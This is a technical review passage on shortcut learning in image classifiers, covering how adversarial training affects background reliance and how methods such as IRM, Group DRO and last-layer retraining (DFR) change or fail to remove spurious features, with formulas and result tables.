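Moayeri and colleagues ran their main experiments on twenty networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, half of them ResNet-18s and half ResNet-50s. The networks of each architecture covered five $\ell_2$ budgets, from 0.25 to 5, and five $\ell_\infty$ budgets, from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell as the budgets grew. For ResNet-50, it was 75.80% after standard training, 56.13% at the largest $\ell_2$ budget and 54.53% at the largest $\ell_\infty$ budget.

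Their cleanest test uses ImageNet-9, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. In one version, each background comes from another image of the same class, and in the other, from an image of a randomly chosen class. The difference in accuracy between the two versions is called the background gap. Both versions contain pasted objects, so any difficulty caused by pasting should affect both accuracies about equally.

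Nine of the ten networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks had larger background gaps than the standard networks, as did five of the ten trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The differences were clearer when the gap was measured as a share of each network's accuracy. With random backgrounds, the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, while the ResNet-50 trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 lost 18.9%.

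On Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer for each network on the biased training set, then compared accuracy on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks had a larger accuracy gap than the standard network with the same architecture. On both datasets, the gaps grew almost steadily with the perturbation budget.

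The larger gap on Waterbirds shows that the complete classifier, including its new layer, relied more on the background, but not why. Adversarial training may have made the background easier for the new layer to use, or it may have removed fine details that distinguish one bird from another.

A third test uses ObjectNet, a set of photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Moayeri and colleagues also tested the networks on ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as noise and blur to ImageNet pictures but leaves each object in its usual surroundings. They divided each network's accuracy on each dataset by its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. The ImageNet-C ratio was about the same for all networks, but the ObjectNet ratio was lower after adversarial training.

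They interpret this as evidence that adversarial training does harm specifically when the usual correlations no longer hold. ObjectNet is weaker evidence than ImageNet-9, though, because rotation and viewpoint change how the object itself looks. A network that relies on the object's outline could misclassify a chair lying on its side even if it ignored the background. The ratio can also fall just because a network is less accurate. If every network's accuracy were 40 percentage points lower on ObjectNet, the ratio would be 0.47 for a network with an ordinary accuracy of 75.8% and 0.29 for one with 56.1%, even if both relied on the background equally.

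Lower accuracy could affect the other tests too. According to *Corner Cases* (2025), earlier research concluded that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds. Adversarial training might therefore increase background reliance partly by lowering accuracy. Comparing networks with similar ordinary accuracy could test this. Two candidates are the ResNet-50 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 (70.43%) and the standard ResNet-18 (69.79%), although their architectures differ.

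Moayeri and colleagues repeated the tests on wider ResNets and five other convolutional architectures, with broadly similar results. The wide ResNet-50 trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 had a background gap on ImageNet-9 one and a half times that of the standard version. But with $\ell_\infty$ training, some wide networks seemed to rely on the background less than the standard one did, which they say their theory does not explain. All the adversarially trained networks in these experiments were convolutional, so the results may not apply to transformers or to models that link images with text.

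### Noise on the object and noise behind it

Another way to measure reliance on the background is to damage one part of the image and see how much accuracy drops. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues did this in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), using RIVAL10, a dataset they built from about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as birds, ships and trucks. Crowd workers outlined the object in each image, along with up to 18 attributes such as wings, wheels and floppy ears.

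The researchers added random noise either to the object or to the background, at seven strengths. Let $a_{\text{fg}}$ be a network's accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), $a_{\text{bg}}$ its accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ the average of the two. The relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) is

$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{\text{bg}}-a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

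The numerator is large if noise on the object lowers accuracy much more than noise on the background. The denominator is the largest possible difference between two accuracies whose average is $\bar a$. Dividing by it adjusts for the fact that some networks tolerate noise better than others. The score lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose a network is 80% accurate with a noisy background and 60% accurate with a noisy object. Its average is 70%, and at that average the two accuracies can differ by at most 60 points, so its RFS is $20/60\approx0.33$. A second network scores 95% and 85%. The difference is only 10 points, but the largest possible difference at its 90% average is 20, so its RFS is higher, at 0.50.

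The study compared standard ResNets, adversarially trained ResNets, vision transformers, and contrastively trained models, which learn to match related images, or images with their captions. Each model received a new final layer for the ten classes. The adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of any group, much lower than that of the standard ResNets.

In another test, which replaced the background with plain grey, the adversarially trained ResNets were among the models that lost the most accuracy. Training a new final layer on these images restored high accuracy only for the transformers, so removing the background seems to have changed the ResNets' internal features in a way that a new final layer could not correct.

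### Do the noise scores measure the background?

A network can have a low RFS without relying heavily on the background. Noise destroys an object's fine texture but leaves its outline visible, since the edge of the noisy area follows the edge of the object. If adversarial training makes a network rely on the outline instead of the texture, noise on the object will do less harm and the RFS will fall, even if the network relies on the background no more than before.

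Results from a larger dataset support this possibility. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended Salient ImageNet to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with more than a million masks. It introduced relative core sensitivity (RCS), which applies the RFS formula to core regions instead of the object and doesn't require a new final layer. RCS averaged 0.44 for standard ResNets and 0.38 for adversarially trained ones, so the adversarially trained models were relatively less sensitive to core regions.

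The table shows results separately for $\ell_2$ budgets of 1 and 3. The two middle columns give the accuracy each network lost, in percentage points.

| Network | Accuracy without noise | Lost to noise outside the core | Lost to noise on the core | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 85.4% | 6.7 | 37.2 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-18, budget 1 | 86.4% | 11.1 | 47.4 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-18, budget 3 | 80.8% | 8.0 | 32.8 | 0.31 |
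| ResNet-50, standard | 92.2% | 7.8 | 34.6 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50, budget 1 | 91.7% | 7.1 | 35.5 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50, budget 3 | 82.0% | 5.1 | 25.7 | 0.31 |

With a budget of 1, the RCS was no lower than after standard training, so the lower average comes entirely from the networks with a budget of 3. For ResNet-50, this larger budget reduced the harm from noise both on and outside the core. Noise on the core caused 82% of the combined loss for the standard ResNet-50 and 84% for the one with a budget of 3, so by this measure the adversarially trained network relied on the core at least as much. For ResNet-18, the share fell from 85% to 80%.

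The RCS formula is partly responsible for the less accurate networks' lower scores. It assumes that any network could reach 100% accuracy under noise, but a network that is 82% accurate without noise is unlikely to come close to that. The formula therefore overestimates the largest possible difference in accuracy for these networks, which lowers their scores. A lower RCS is thus weak evidence that a network relies more on the background. Tests that replace the background, such as ImageNet-9, don't have this problem because the object stays the same.

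The two noise studies also found different effects of the attack budget. On RIVAL10, budgets of 1 and 3 gave a similar RFS, whereas on Salient ImageNet only the larger budget lowered the RCS. The difference may arise because the RIVAL10 networks were given a new final layer trained on ten broad classes, which need not use details that the original 1,000-class task required. Singla and colleagues consider their results empirically stronger because they used more images and did not alter the networks.

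Across Moayeri and colleagues' twenty networks, both the RFS and the RCS fell as the $\ell_2$ budget grew, but only the RFS fell with $\ell_\infty$ training. They suggest that spurious features have a smaller scale with 1,000 classes because a smaller change to the background can make it match some other class. Under their theory, $\ell_\infty$ training would then favour such features less. An independent measurement of scale would make this explanation more convincing, but they do not provide one.

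Singla and colleagues also studied errors on images without added noise. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that had supplied the masks, they compared the images it correctly assigned to each class with those it wrongly assigned to that class. In 84 of 324 classes, the wrongly assigned images activated the class's spurious features more strongly, and its core features less strongly, than the correctly assigned ones did. The network labelled one picture of a fireboat "airship", apparently because of the cloudy sky.

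In 17 classes, the correctly classified images had stronger spurious features and weaker core features. A flame helped the network recognise a matchstick that was mostly outside the picture. These results suggest that spurious features influence an adversarially trained network's answers and do more harm than good. But without the same analysis of a standard network, we can't tell whether adversarial training strengthened their influence.

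### What the attribution maps missed

In the RIVAL10 study, Moayeri and colleagues also used IoU to measure how much Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the object. The average IoU was similar across models, although their RFS differed greatly. The adversarially trained ResNets did well on some other measures of overlap, so the maps did not show that they used the background more.

The maps were still useful for individual images. The researchers sorted the images by how much higher the map's values were on the object than on the background, then looked at those with the smallest difference. There they found water and coastlines in images of ships, and branches and bird feeders in images of birds.

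The noise score has its own weaknesses, so its disagreement with the maps does not by itself prove the maps wrong. The test with grey backgrounds is better evidence because it changed the background directly. The adversarially trained ResNets still had larger losses than the standard ones in that test, a difference that the average overlap with the object did not show.

### A colour cue that resists attack

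In one experiment, Moayeri and colleagues added a colour cast to whole CIFAR-10 images, not only their backgrounds, by raising one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They made most images from the first five classes redder and most from the other five greener, and gave the remaining minority the opposite cast. The ratio of majority to minority images was up to 19 to 1.

They trained a ResNet-18 on each version using standard training, then attacked it using test images with the same mix of colours as the training images. Accuracy under attack was higher when colour was more strongly correlated with the classes. Accuracy without an attack also rose, but the gain under attack was up to four times as large. Making images brighter or darker, instead of redder or greener, had a similar effect.

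The size of the cast helps to explain this. At 0.25, the cast is about eight times the budget of 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, so an attacker with that budget could not remove it. The cast narrows the ten possible classes to five, and this information remains reliable while the attacker disrupts finer details.

The CIFAR-10 experiment shows that relying on a spurious colour can improve accuracy under attack, which adversarial training optimises. It does not show that adversarial training increases reliance on colour, because these networks had standard training. The result agrees with the calculation for Colored MNIST, where the colour rule had a lower error under attack than the shape rule. Both results hold only while the colour keeps its relation to the label. The CIFAR-10 test images preserved that relation, so the higher accuracy under attack would not persist if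 the colours were reversed.

### More shape and more background

Chen and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks follow shape much more often than standard ones when shape and texture conflict. This does not contradict the evidence that adversarially trained networks rely more on the background, because shape and texture cues can each come from either the object or the background. The table gives examples for a picture of a ship.

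| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| **Object** | Outline of the hull | Rust and rivets |
| **Background** | Line of the coast | Ripples on the water |

Tests of shape against texture measure which of the two a network relies on, while tests with new backgrounds measure how much it relies on the background rather than the object. A ship classifier that stopped using rust and rivets and started using the outline of the hull and the coast would follow shape more often and also depend more on the background.

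Adversarial training might well have this effect, as in Tsipras and colleagues' example, because small pixel changes can disrupt rust and rivets but can hardly hide a hull, a coastline or a large area of blue. This effect would also fit the changes in Chen and colleagues' AlexNet, which lost dog and cat detectors and gained sky and ceiling detectors.

This account fits both sets of results, but neither tests it. A direct test would vary the background and the object's texture independently in the same images and measure how much the networks' answers depend on each. It should also include silhouettes on misleading backgrounds, to check whether greater use of the object's outline offsets greater use of the background.

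### When adversarial training could help

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* presents a recent theory of when adversarial training should reduce reliance on a spurious feature. The task is to classify inputs as $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature always points towards the correct class on average, but its values for the two classes overlap. The spurious feature matches the label with probability $\zeta$. Because the core feature alone leaves some uncertainty about the class, a model given standard training also relies on the spurious one.

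The analysis replaces adversarial training with a simpler procedure in two stages. The first stage trains a linear classifier on the original data and uses it to calculate an attack on every example. The second trains a new classifier on the attacked data. The outcome depends on $\zeta$ and on the separability of each feature, which is the squared distance of a class average from zero relative to the feature's variance:

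$$m=\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

Here $\mu$ is the feature's average for class $+1$ when the feature agrees with the label, and $\Sigma$ is the feature's covariance matrix.

To see why separability matters, suppose each feature is a single number with a variance of 1, and the spurious feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. If we multiply every value by the label, a positive value points to the correct class. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget of 1, chosen to be large so that the effect is visible, then lowers both features by 1.

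| | Core average, before and after | Spurious average, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature more separable ($\mu=2$ against 1) | 2 → 1 | 0.9 → −0.1 |
| Spurious feature more separable ($\mu=1$ against 2) | 1 → 0 | 1.8 → 0.8 |

In the first case, the attack removes nearly all the useful information from the spurious feature's average, so a classifier trained on the attacked data has to rely on the core feature. In the second, the attack removes the information from the core feature's average, which leaves the spurious feature as the better predictor of the label.

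The full analysis uses a much smaller budget of 0.01 and measures accuracy on test data in which the spurious feature is not correlated with the label. When the training correlation is moderate, training with $\ell_\infty$ attacks improves this accuracy over a wide range of separabilities. When the correlation is strong, it improves accuracy if the core feature is more separable and reduces it if the spurious feature is more separable. Training with $\ell_2$ attacks does not consistently improve accuracy.

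Tests on artificial data with two features agreed with these predictions, both for the two-stage procedure and for ordinary adversarial training. But the classifiers were linear, and the theory has not yet been tested on images. It could help explain why $\ell_\infty$ training raised background reliance in some of the ImageNet networks and apparently lowered it in a few others, but separability is hard to measure in photographs, so nobody can yet use the theory to predict which networks will improve.

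The training data may matter more than any of these settings. *Corner Cases* describes a study that ranked ImageNet pictures by their spurious cues and found that a model's reliance on these cues depended more on its training data than on its training method. Adversarial training changes the method but keeps the same pictures and labels, so ships, for example, still nearly always appear on water in the training data.

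## Do group and invariance objectives remove the feature or only stop using it?

Unlike adversarial training, group and invariance objectives directly target the correlation between cue and label. They can greatly reduce a network's reliance on a cue, but the network's activations may still encode it, because the most common of these objectives constrain only the output.

### One classifier for every environment

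Arjovsky and colleagues based IRM on the idea that a spurious feature predicts the label better in some environments than in others, while a core feature predicts it equally well in all of them. In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, while shape matches it 75% of the time in both.

IRM divides the network into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an image into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into an answer. If $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

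$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every } e$$

The constraint requires the same classifier to be best in every environment. A representation that keeps only colour violates it, because the best estimate for a red digit is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other.

Checking this constraint exactly would mean finding the best classifier for each environment again after every change to $\Phi$. The practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty instead:

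$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_e\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R^e(w\cdot\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole network, $w$ is a single number that multiplies its output, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each training step has four parts.

1. Calculate the average loss on a batch of images from each environment.
2. For each environment, calculate how fast the loss would change if one scaled all the network's outputs up slightly.
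3. Square this rate, multiply it by $\lambda$ and add it to that environment's loss.
4. Add up the results and update the network to reduce the total.

Suppose a network uses only colour and fits the pooled data, where colour is right 85% of the time. Its log-odds output for a red digit is $\ln(0.85/0.15)\approx1.73$. The correct value is 1.39 in one environment and 2.20 in the other, so smaller outputs would reduce the loss in the first and larger outputs would reduce it in the second. Both environments therefore add to the penalty. A network that uses only shape can output $\ln 3\approx1.10$, which is correct in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

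Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on Colored MNIST ten times with each method. The table gives the average accuracies, along with those of a network trained on greyscale images and the theoretical best for a model that ignores colour.

| Method | Training | Test (colour reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
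| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

Reversing the colours lowered accuracy by 70.3 points after standard training, 3.9 after IRM and 0.5 for the greyscale network. IRM therefore removed nearly all, but probably not all, of the reliance on colour. Its test accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across runs.

These figures do not show whether the IRM network still encoded colour. In IRMv1, $\Phi$ is the network's final output, so the penalty does not apply to the hidden layers. They can encode colour without increasing the penalty if the later weights cancel it out.

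### A penalty that the wrong model can pass

The practical penalty is also weaker than the original constraint. It tests only whether scaling all outputs by the same number would help, whereas the constraint allows the classifier to treat each output differently. Arjovsky and colleagues had suggested that a non-invariant model could pass such a test. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) presents a simple case in which this happens.

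A simplified version of Colored MNIST has two inputs, shape and colour, each coded as $+1$ or $-1$ like the label. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. Colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and the label.

The table shows what each method predicts when shape is $+1$. When both inputs change sign, so does the prediction.

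| Method | Prediction, colour agrees | Prediction, colour disagrees | Loss in training environments | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, scaling test only | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

With the original constraint, IRM ignores colour, as intended. With the scaling test, it depends on colour even more than standard training does.

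The wrong predictor passes because its errors cancel. In the first training environment, the best prediction is 0.946 when colour agrees with shape and 0.385 when it does not. The predictor gives 0.956 and 0.294, so its first value is slightly too high and its second is clearly too low. Scaling both up would correct the second but worsen the first. At a scale of exactly 1 the two effects balance, so the derivative is zero. The predictor still fails the original constraint, because a classifier that could adjust the two values separately would change them, and by different amounts in each environment.

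More environments of this kind would not help. The derivative is linear in how often colour disagrees with the label, so if it is zero for a predictor in two environments, it is zero in all of them.

The damage in this example is only to confidence. All the predictors are right 90% of the time in the test, because they all follow shape when the two inputs conflict. Solving the equations for predictors of this form shows that the false solution exists only if label noise makes shape disagree with the label less than about 15% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST, where the figure is 25%, the scaling test leads to the right predictor. IRM's best-known success therefore depends partly on a noise level that its designers chose for other reasons.

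Kamath and colleagues also point out that IRM is very sensitive to sampling, because a predictor that is invariant over the whole distribution usually looks slightly variable in a finite sample. They cite a 2021 benchmark study by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, which found that standard training with modern networks and data augmentation matched the best specialised methods for handling new environments.

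### Training for the worst group

Group DRO uses more specific information than IRM, a group for every training image. With $n_g$ images in group $g$, it solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;\,x_i,y_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one image. The choice of groups decides whether this discourages a shortcut. If the groups were the two training environments of Colored MNIST, colour would be right at least 80% of the time in both and shape only 75%, so the objective would still favour colour. If the groups combine label and colour, a colour-only rule scores 0% on the two groups where they disagree, while shape scores 75% on all four.

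To train large networks this way, Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight $q_g$. For an example from group $g$ with loss $\ell$, the algorithm does the following.

1. It multiplies $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, so groups with high losses gain weight.
2. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It takes an ordinary training step on the example, multiplied by $q_g$.

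Group DRO can fail in large networks because they can memorise the few training images that contradict the shortcut. Once a network fits all its training images, including the 56 waterbirds on land, the loss is close to zero in every group and there is almost nothing left to reduce. Group DRO therefore needs a way to prevent a perfect fit, such as a strong penalty on large weights or stopping training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds for a ResNet-50.

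| Setting | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, full training | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Best settings from a wider search | 63.7% | 91.4% |

On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, both objectives gave 41.1% under the usual settings. The choice of objective made a difference only when the researchers also stopped the model from fitting the training data perfectly.

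Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. Used with the strong weight penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

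Simply sampling all four groups equally often reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, so most of the gain there came from rebalancing the data.

### Replacing only the last layer

In deep feature reweighting (DFR), Kirichenko and colleagues retrain only the last layer of a network. They keep the features from standard training, which needs no group labels, and replace the final linear layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a small set with equally many images from each group. The regression includes a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to exactly zero. To use more of the data, they fit the layer on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

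On Waterbirds, DFR raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above Group DRO's 91.4%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Since DFR left the features unchanged, the standard network must already have encoded the birds well.

In another test that supports this, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. The worst-group accuracy of a network with standard training rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong background improved from 38.4% to 94%. All these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have taught them much of what they encoded about birds.

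DFR worked less well when the preferred cue was texture. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on pictures with randomised textures raised the network's use of shape in cue-conflict pictures from 21.4% to only 34.0%. Training all of a network's layers on texture-randomised pictures gives about 81%. A new last layer can only reweight the features that the network has already learned.

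### A harder benchmark

The Waterbirds results date from 2019 and 2022, and the dataset has one known cue and two classes. *Corner Cases* tested DFR on a harder benchmark made from ImageNet. The paper cut objects out of images, erased them from their backgrounds with an image-filling tool, and pasted them back at three sizes, in the centre or a corner, on either their own background or one from another class. The easy groups contain larger objects on their own backgrounds, and the hard groups contain smaller objects on backgrounds from another class.

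They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on a training set in which 80% of the images came from the easy groups. They then used DFR to retrain its last layer on the same number of images from each group. They also fine-tuned the whole network on balanced data. The last row of the table averages the results they published for each group and object size.

| Method | Easy groups | Hard groups | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|
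| Standard fine-tuning | 74.8% | 57.6% | 65.9% |
| DFR | 72.5% | 59.8% | 66.0% |
| Balanced fine-tuning of the whole network | 75.1% | 62.2% | 68.6% |

DFR gained only about two points on the hard groups and lost about as much on the easy ones. Balanced fine-tuning of the whole network did better on both, which suggests that the features themselves needed to change. But the network was also trained on more small objects during balanced fine-tuning, so it may have become better at recognising them without relying less on the background.

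Grad-CAM maps from the same study seem to fit the second explanation less well. One picture shows a small stick insect pasted onto an outdoor scene. The ImageNet network labelled it "whiptail", a kind of lizard, and a network fine-tuned only on easy images labelled it "partridge". Both maps highlighted the background. The network with balanced fine-tuning labelled it correctly, and its map mostly highlighted the insect.

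This is weak evidence, because the study shows only a few examples. If each map explains the class its network predicted, as is usual, the maps also explain different classes. Maps for "partridge" and "stick insect" could differ even within one network.

### Which neurons respond to the cue?

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, used Grad-CAM to examine individual neurons after such repairs. For neuron $i$ in the penultimate layer and image $j$, they draw a Grad-CAM map and set its values above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0. This gives a binary map $b_{ij}$. A second binary map, $m_j$, marks the region of the spurious feature. The neuron spurious score, or s-score, is the share of the neuron's highlighted area that lies in the spurious region, averaged over $N$ images:

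$$s_i=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\sum b_{ij}\odot m_j}{\sum b_{ij}}$$

The sums run over all pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel. If a neuron's map covers ten cells of an image and seven of them lie on the cue, the image contributes 0.7.

Le and colleagues calculated the scores on 50 training images for a ResNet-18 that classifies skin lesions in photographs from the ISIC archive as benign or malignant. Nearly half the benign images in the training set contain a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones do. For the test, they inserted patches into malignant images.

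The scores ranged from 0.0 to 0.8. Neurons near the top of this range consistently highlighted the patch, and those near the bottom highlighted the lesion. Many in between highlighted one or the other depending on the image.

The researchers then removed the neurons with scores above 0.7 by setting their output weights to zero. They also retrained the last layer on group-balanced data, with and without those neurons. The table shows the accuracy on each group.

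| Network | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92% | 99% | 57% | 37% |
| High-scoring neurons removed | 90% | 100% | 59% | 40% |
| Last layer retrained | 81% | 99% | 75% | 51% |
| Both | 81% | 99% | 77% | 56% |

Accuracy on the worst group, malignant lesions with a patch, rose from 37% to 56%. Le and colleagues conclude that switching off the neurons improves robustness. But the effect of the patch hardly changed. On malignant lesions, the patch lowered accuracy by 20 points in the standard network, 19 after switching off the neurons, 24 after retraining and 21 after both.

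Retraining seems to have helped mainly by making the network answer "malignant" more often. This raised accuracy on malignant lesions with or without a patch, and lowered it on benign lesions without one. Worst-group accuracy rose by 19 points, but the differences in accuracy show no sign that the network relied less on the patch. These differences measure reliance only roughly, because they also depend on how many lesions lie close to the decision boundary.

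### The same accuracy with different features

Full DFR, which also tunes the penalty on the weights, improved performance on the worst group much more. Le and colleagues compared it with PruSC, a method that learns which weights to switch off throughout the trained network and leaves the rest unchanged. The scores in the table are averages over neurons, and all results are for skin lesions.

| Network | Worst-group accuracy | Average s-score | Last-layer weights removed |
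|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 37% | 0.40 | – |
| ResNet-18, DFR | 71% | 0.39 | 80% |
| ResNet-18, PruSC | 73% | 0.18 | 65% |
| Vision transformer, standard | 16% | 0.23 | – |
| Vision transformer, DFR | 76% | 0.26 | 89% |

DFR and PruSC reached almost the same worst-group accuracy with very different sets of neurons. DFR set most of the last layer's weights to zero, but judging by the average score, it removed the neurons that highlighted the patch at about the same rate as the others. On Waterbirds the score also changed little, from 0.45 to 0.42, while worst-group accuracy rose from 46% to 82%.

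Le and colleagues infer that DFR does not truly eliminate the spurious correlation and works by changing how neurons combine. The scores support the claim that the network still encodes the patch, but they do not show that the output still depends on it, because the average ignores the size and sign of the remaining weights. For example, if a patch raises the activation of two neurons equally and their output weights are $+1$ and $-1$, the output stays the same, although both neurons may have high scores. Inserting a patch and comparing the outputs would show whether a given network's output depends on the patch.

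The score is also limited as a measure of encoding because it depends on how much of the image the cue covers. If the background fills three quarters of an image, a neuron that highlights every part equally scores 0.75, so a score of 0.45 on Waterbirds means something different from 0.45 for a small patch. The score also requires a region that contains only the cue, so it doesn't work for a cue such as the colour of a digit.

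The vision transformer's low scores do not necessarily mean that it encoded the patch weakly. Its neurons responded to areas scattered across the image, and Le and colleagues found no clear set that responded only to the patch. When they examined how the transformer processed a part of the image showing a lesion, they found that several attention heads, which pass information between parts of the image, drew heavily on the coloured patch. The transformer apparently mixed the lesion and patch features before the last layer.

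The ResNet mixed them to some extent too. In another experiment, Le and colleagues kept its trained weights and learned which connections to switch off, using training data without the benign images that contain patches. The resulting network was about equally accurate with and without a patch, so it had largely stopped relying on the patch. But its accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%, so some connections that carried information about the patch had also helped to recognise malignant lesions. This network relied much less on the patch than the standard one, yet its worst-group accuracy was far below that of DFR, so worst-group accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much a network relies on a cue.

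### Where in the network the shortcut forms

If DFR can repair a network by changing one layer, the shortcut might seem to be located there. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested this by training different parts of a network on different data. In the simplest version, the network has two parts, a feature extractor and a final classifier. Each learns either from clean data, where the cue does not predict the label, or from skewed data, where it nearly always does. Let $\mathrm{er}(f,c)$ be the error on clean test images, with the extractor's training data given first and the classifier's second. The extractor's two contributions are

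$$\text{encoding}=\mathrm{er}(\text{skewed},\text{skewed})-\mathrm{er}(\text{clean},\text{skewed})$$

$$\text{forgetting}=\mathrm{er}(\text{skewed},\text{clean})-\mathrm{er}(\text{clean},\text{clean})$$

Encoding measures how much the skewed extractor leads a classifier towards the cue. Forgetting measures how much error remains even when the classifier learns from clean data, because the extractor has lost core features. To keep the comparison fair, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained the networks side by side on the same images, with and without the skew, so that their parts could adapt to each other.

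The study divided four architectures into six blocks each and calculated how much each block, from input to output, adds to the total extra error. The skews were a digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures, the backgrounds in Waterbirds, and gender in CelebA. The table shows each block's share of the extra error for ResNet-18, with the final classifier as block 6.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
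|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 11% | 26% | 46% | 16% | 0% |
| Encoding, Waterbirds | 7% | 12% | 19% | 27% | 35% | 0% |
| Encoding, CelebA | 1% | −3% | 9% | 23% | 65% | 6% |
| Forgetting, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 19% | 76% |
| Forgetting, Waterbirds | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 29% | 67% |
| Forgetting, CelebA | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 16% | 80% |

They summarise the pattern as shallow layers encoding the cue and deep layers forgetting the core feature. "Shallow" is relative here, since most of the encoding in CelebA happens just before the classifier. The corner digit enters fairly early, especially in the transformer, where blocks 2 and 3 account for 80% of the encoding. No single block explained the whole shortcut in any experiment.

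The last column helps explain why DFR works and what limits it. On Waterbirds, a classifier trained on clean data removed 67% of the extra error, even with a skewed extractor. The remaining third came from the features. Across all the architectures and datasets in this comparison, the clean classifier left 12% to 33% of the extra error.

### Is it a fault to encode a cue without using it?

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the problem lies mainly in how the last layer weights features, not in the features themselves. They cite a 2022 follow-up by Pavel Izmailov and others that found the features from standard training to be about as good as those from Group DRO. On this view, a feature that no longer affects the output does no harm, and a network that retains it can be used for other tasks. For example, a network that encodes backgrounds as well as birds could also sort photographs by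 habitat.

Le and colleagues consider the unchanged features a weakness. DFR can use only the features learned in standard training, so it fails if the network has learned too little about the core feature, and high average accuracy can hide this. Their concern is supported by DFR's results on Waterbirds, where a third of the extra error remained, and by its small gain on the harder ImageNet benchmark. But both results show that core features were missing or weak, not that the presence of a spurious feature is harmful in itself.

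A network that has only stopped using a cue can start using it again when its last layer is refitted. Suppose the last hidden layer contains one neuron for the core feature and one for a cue, each with the value $+1$ or $-1$, and that the two make independent errors. The core feature is right 90% of the time. On balanced data the cue carries no information, so logistic regression gives the core feature a weight of $\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx2.20$ and the cue a weight of 0. Someone then refits the last layer on data from a new hospital, where the cue is right 95% of the time. The core feature's weight stays at 2.20, but the cue's rises to $\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx2.94$, so the cue determines the prediction whenever the two disagree. If the network had not encoded the cue, the refitted layer could have used only the core feature.

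Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments show the same difference in trained networks. Training the classifier on skewed data, on top of a clean extractor, added almost no error on CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds. On CelebA it added up to 17.5% of the full effect, depending on the architecture. Clean features protected the classifier well against biased data. But they trained the classifier and extractor together, whereas in the hospital example the classifier is trained afterwards, so the protection could be weaker in practice.

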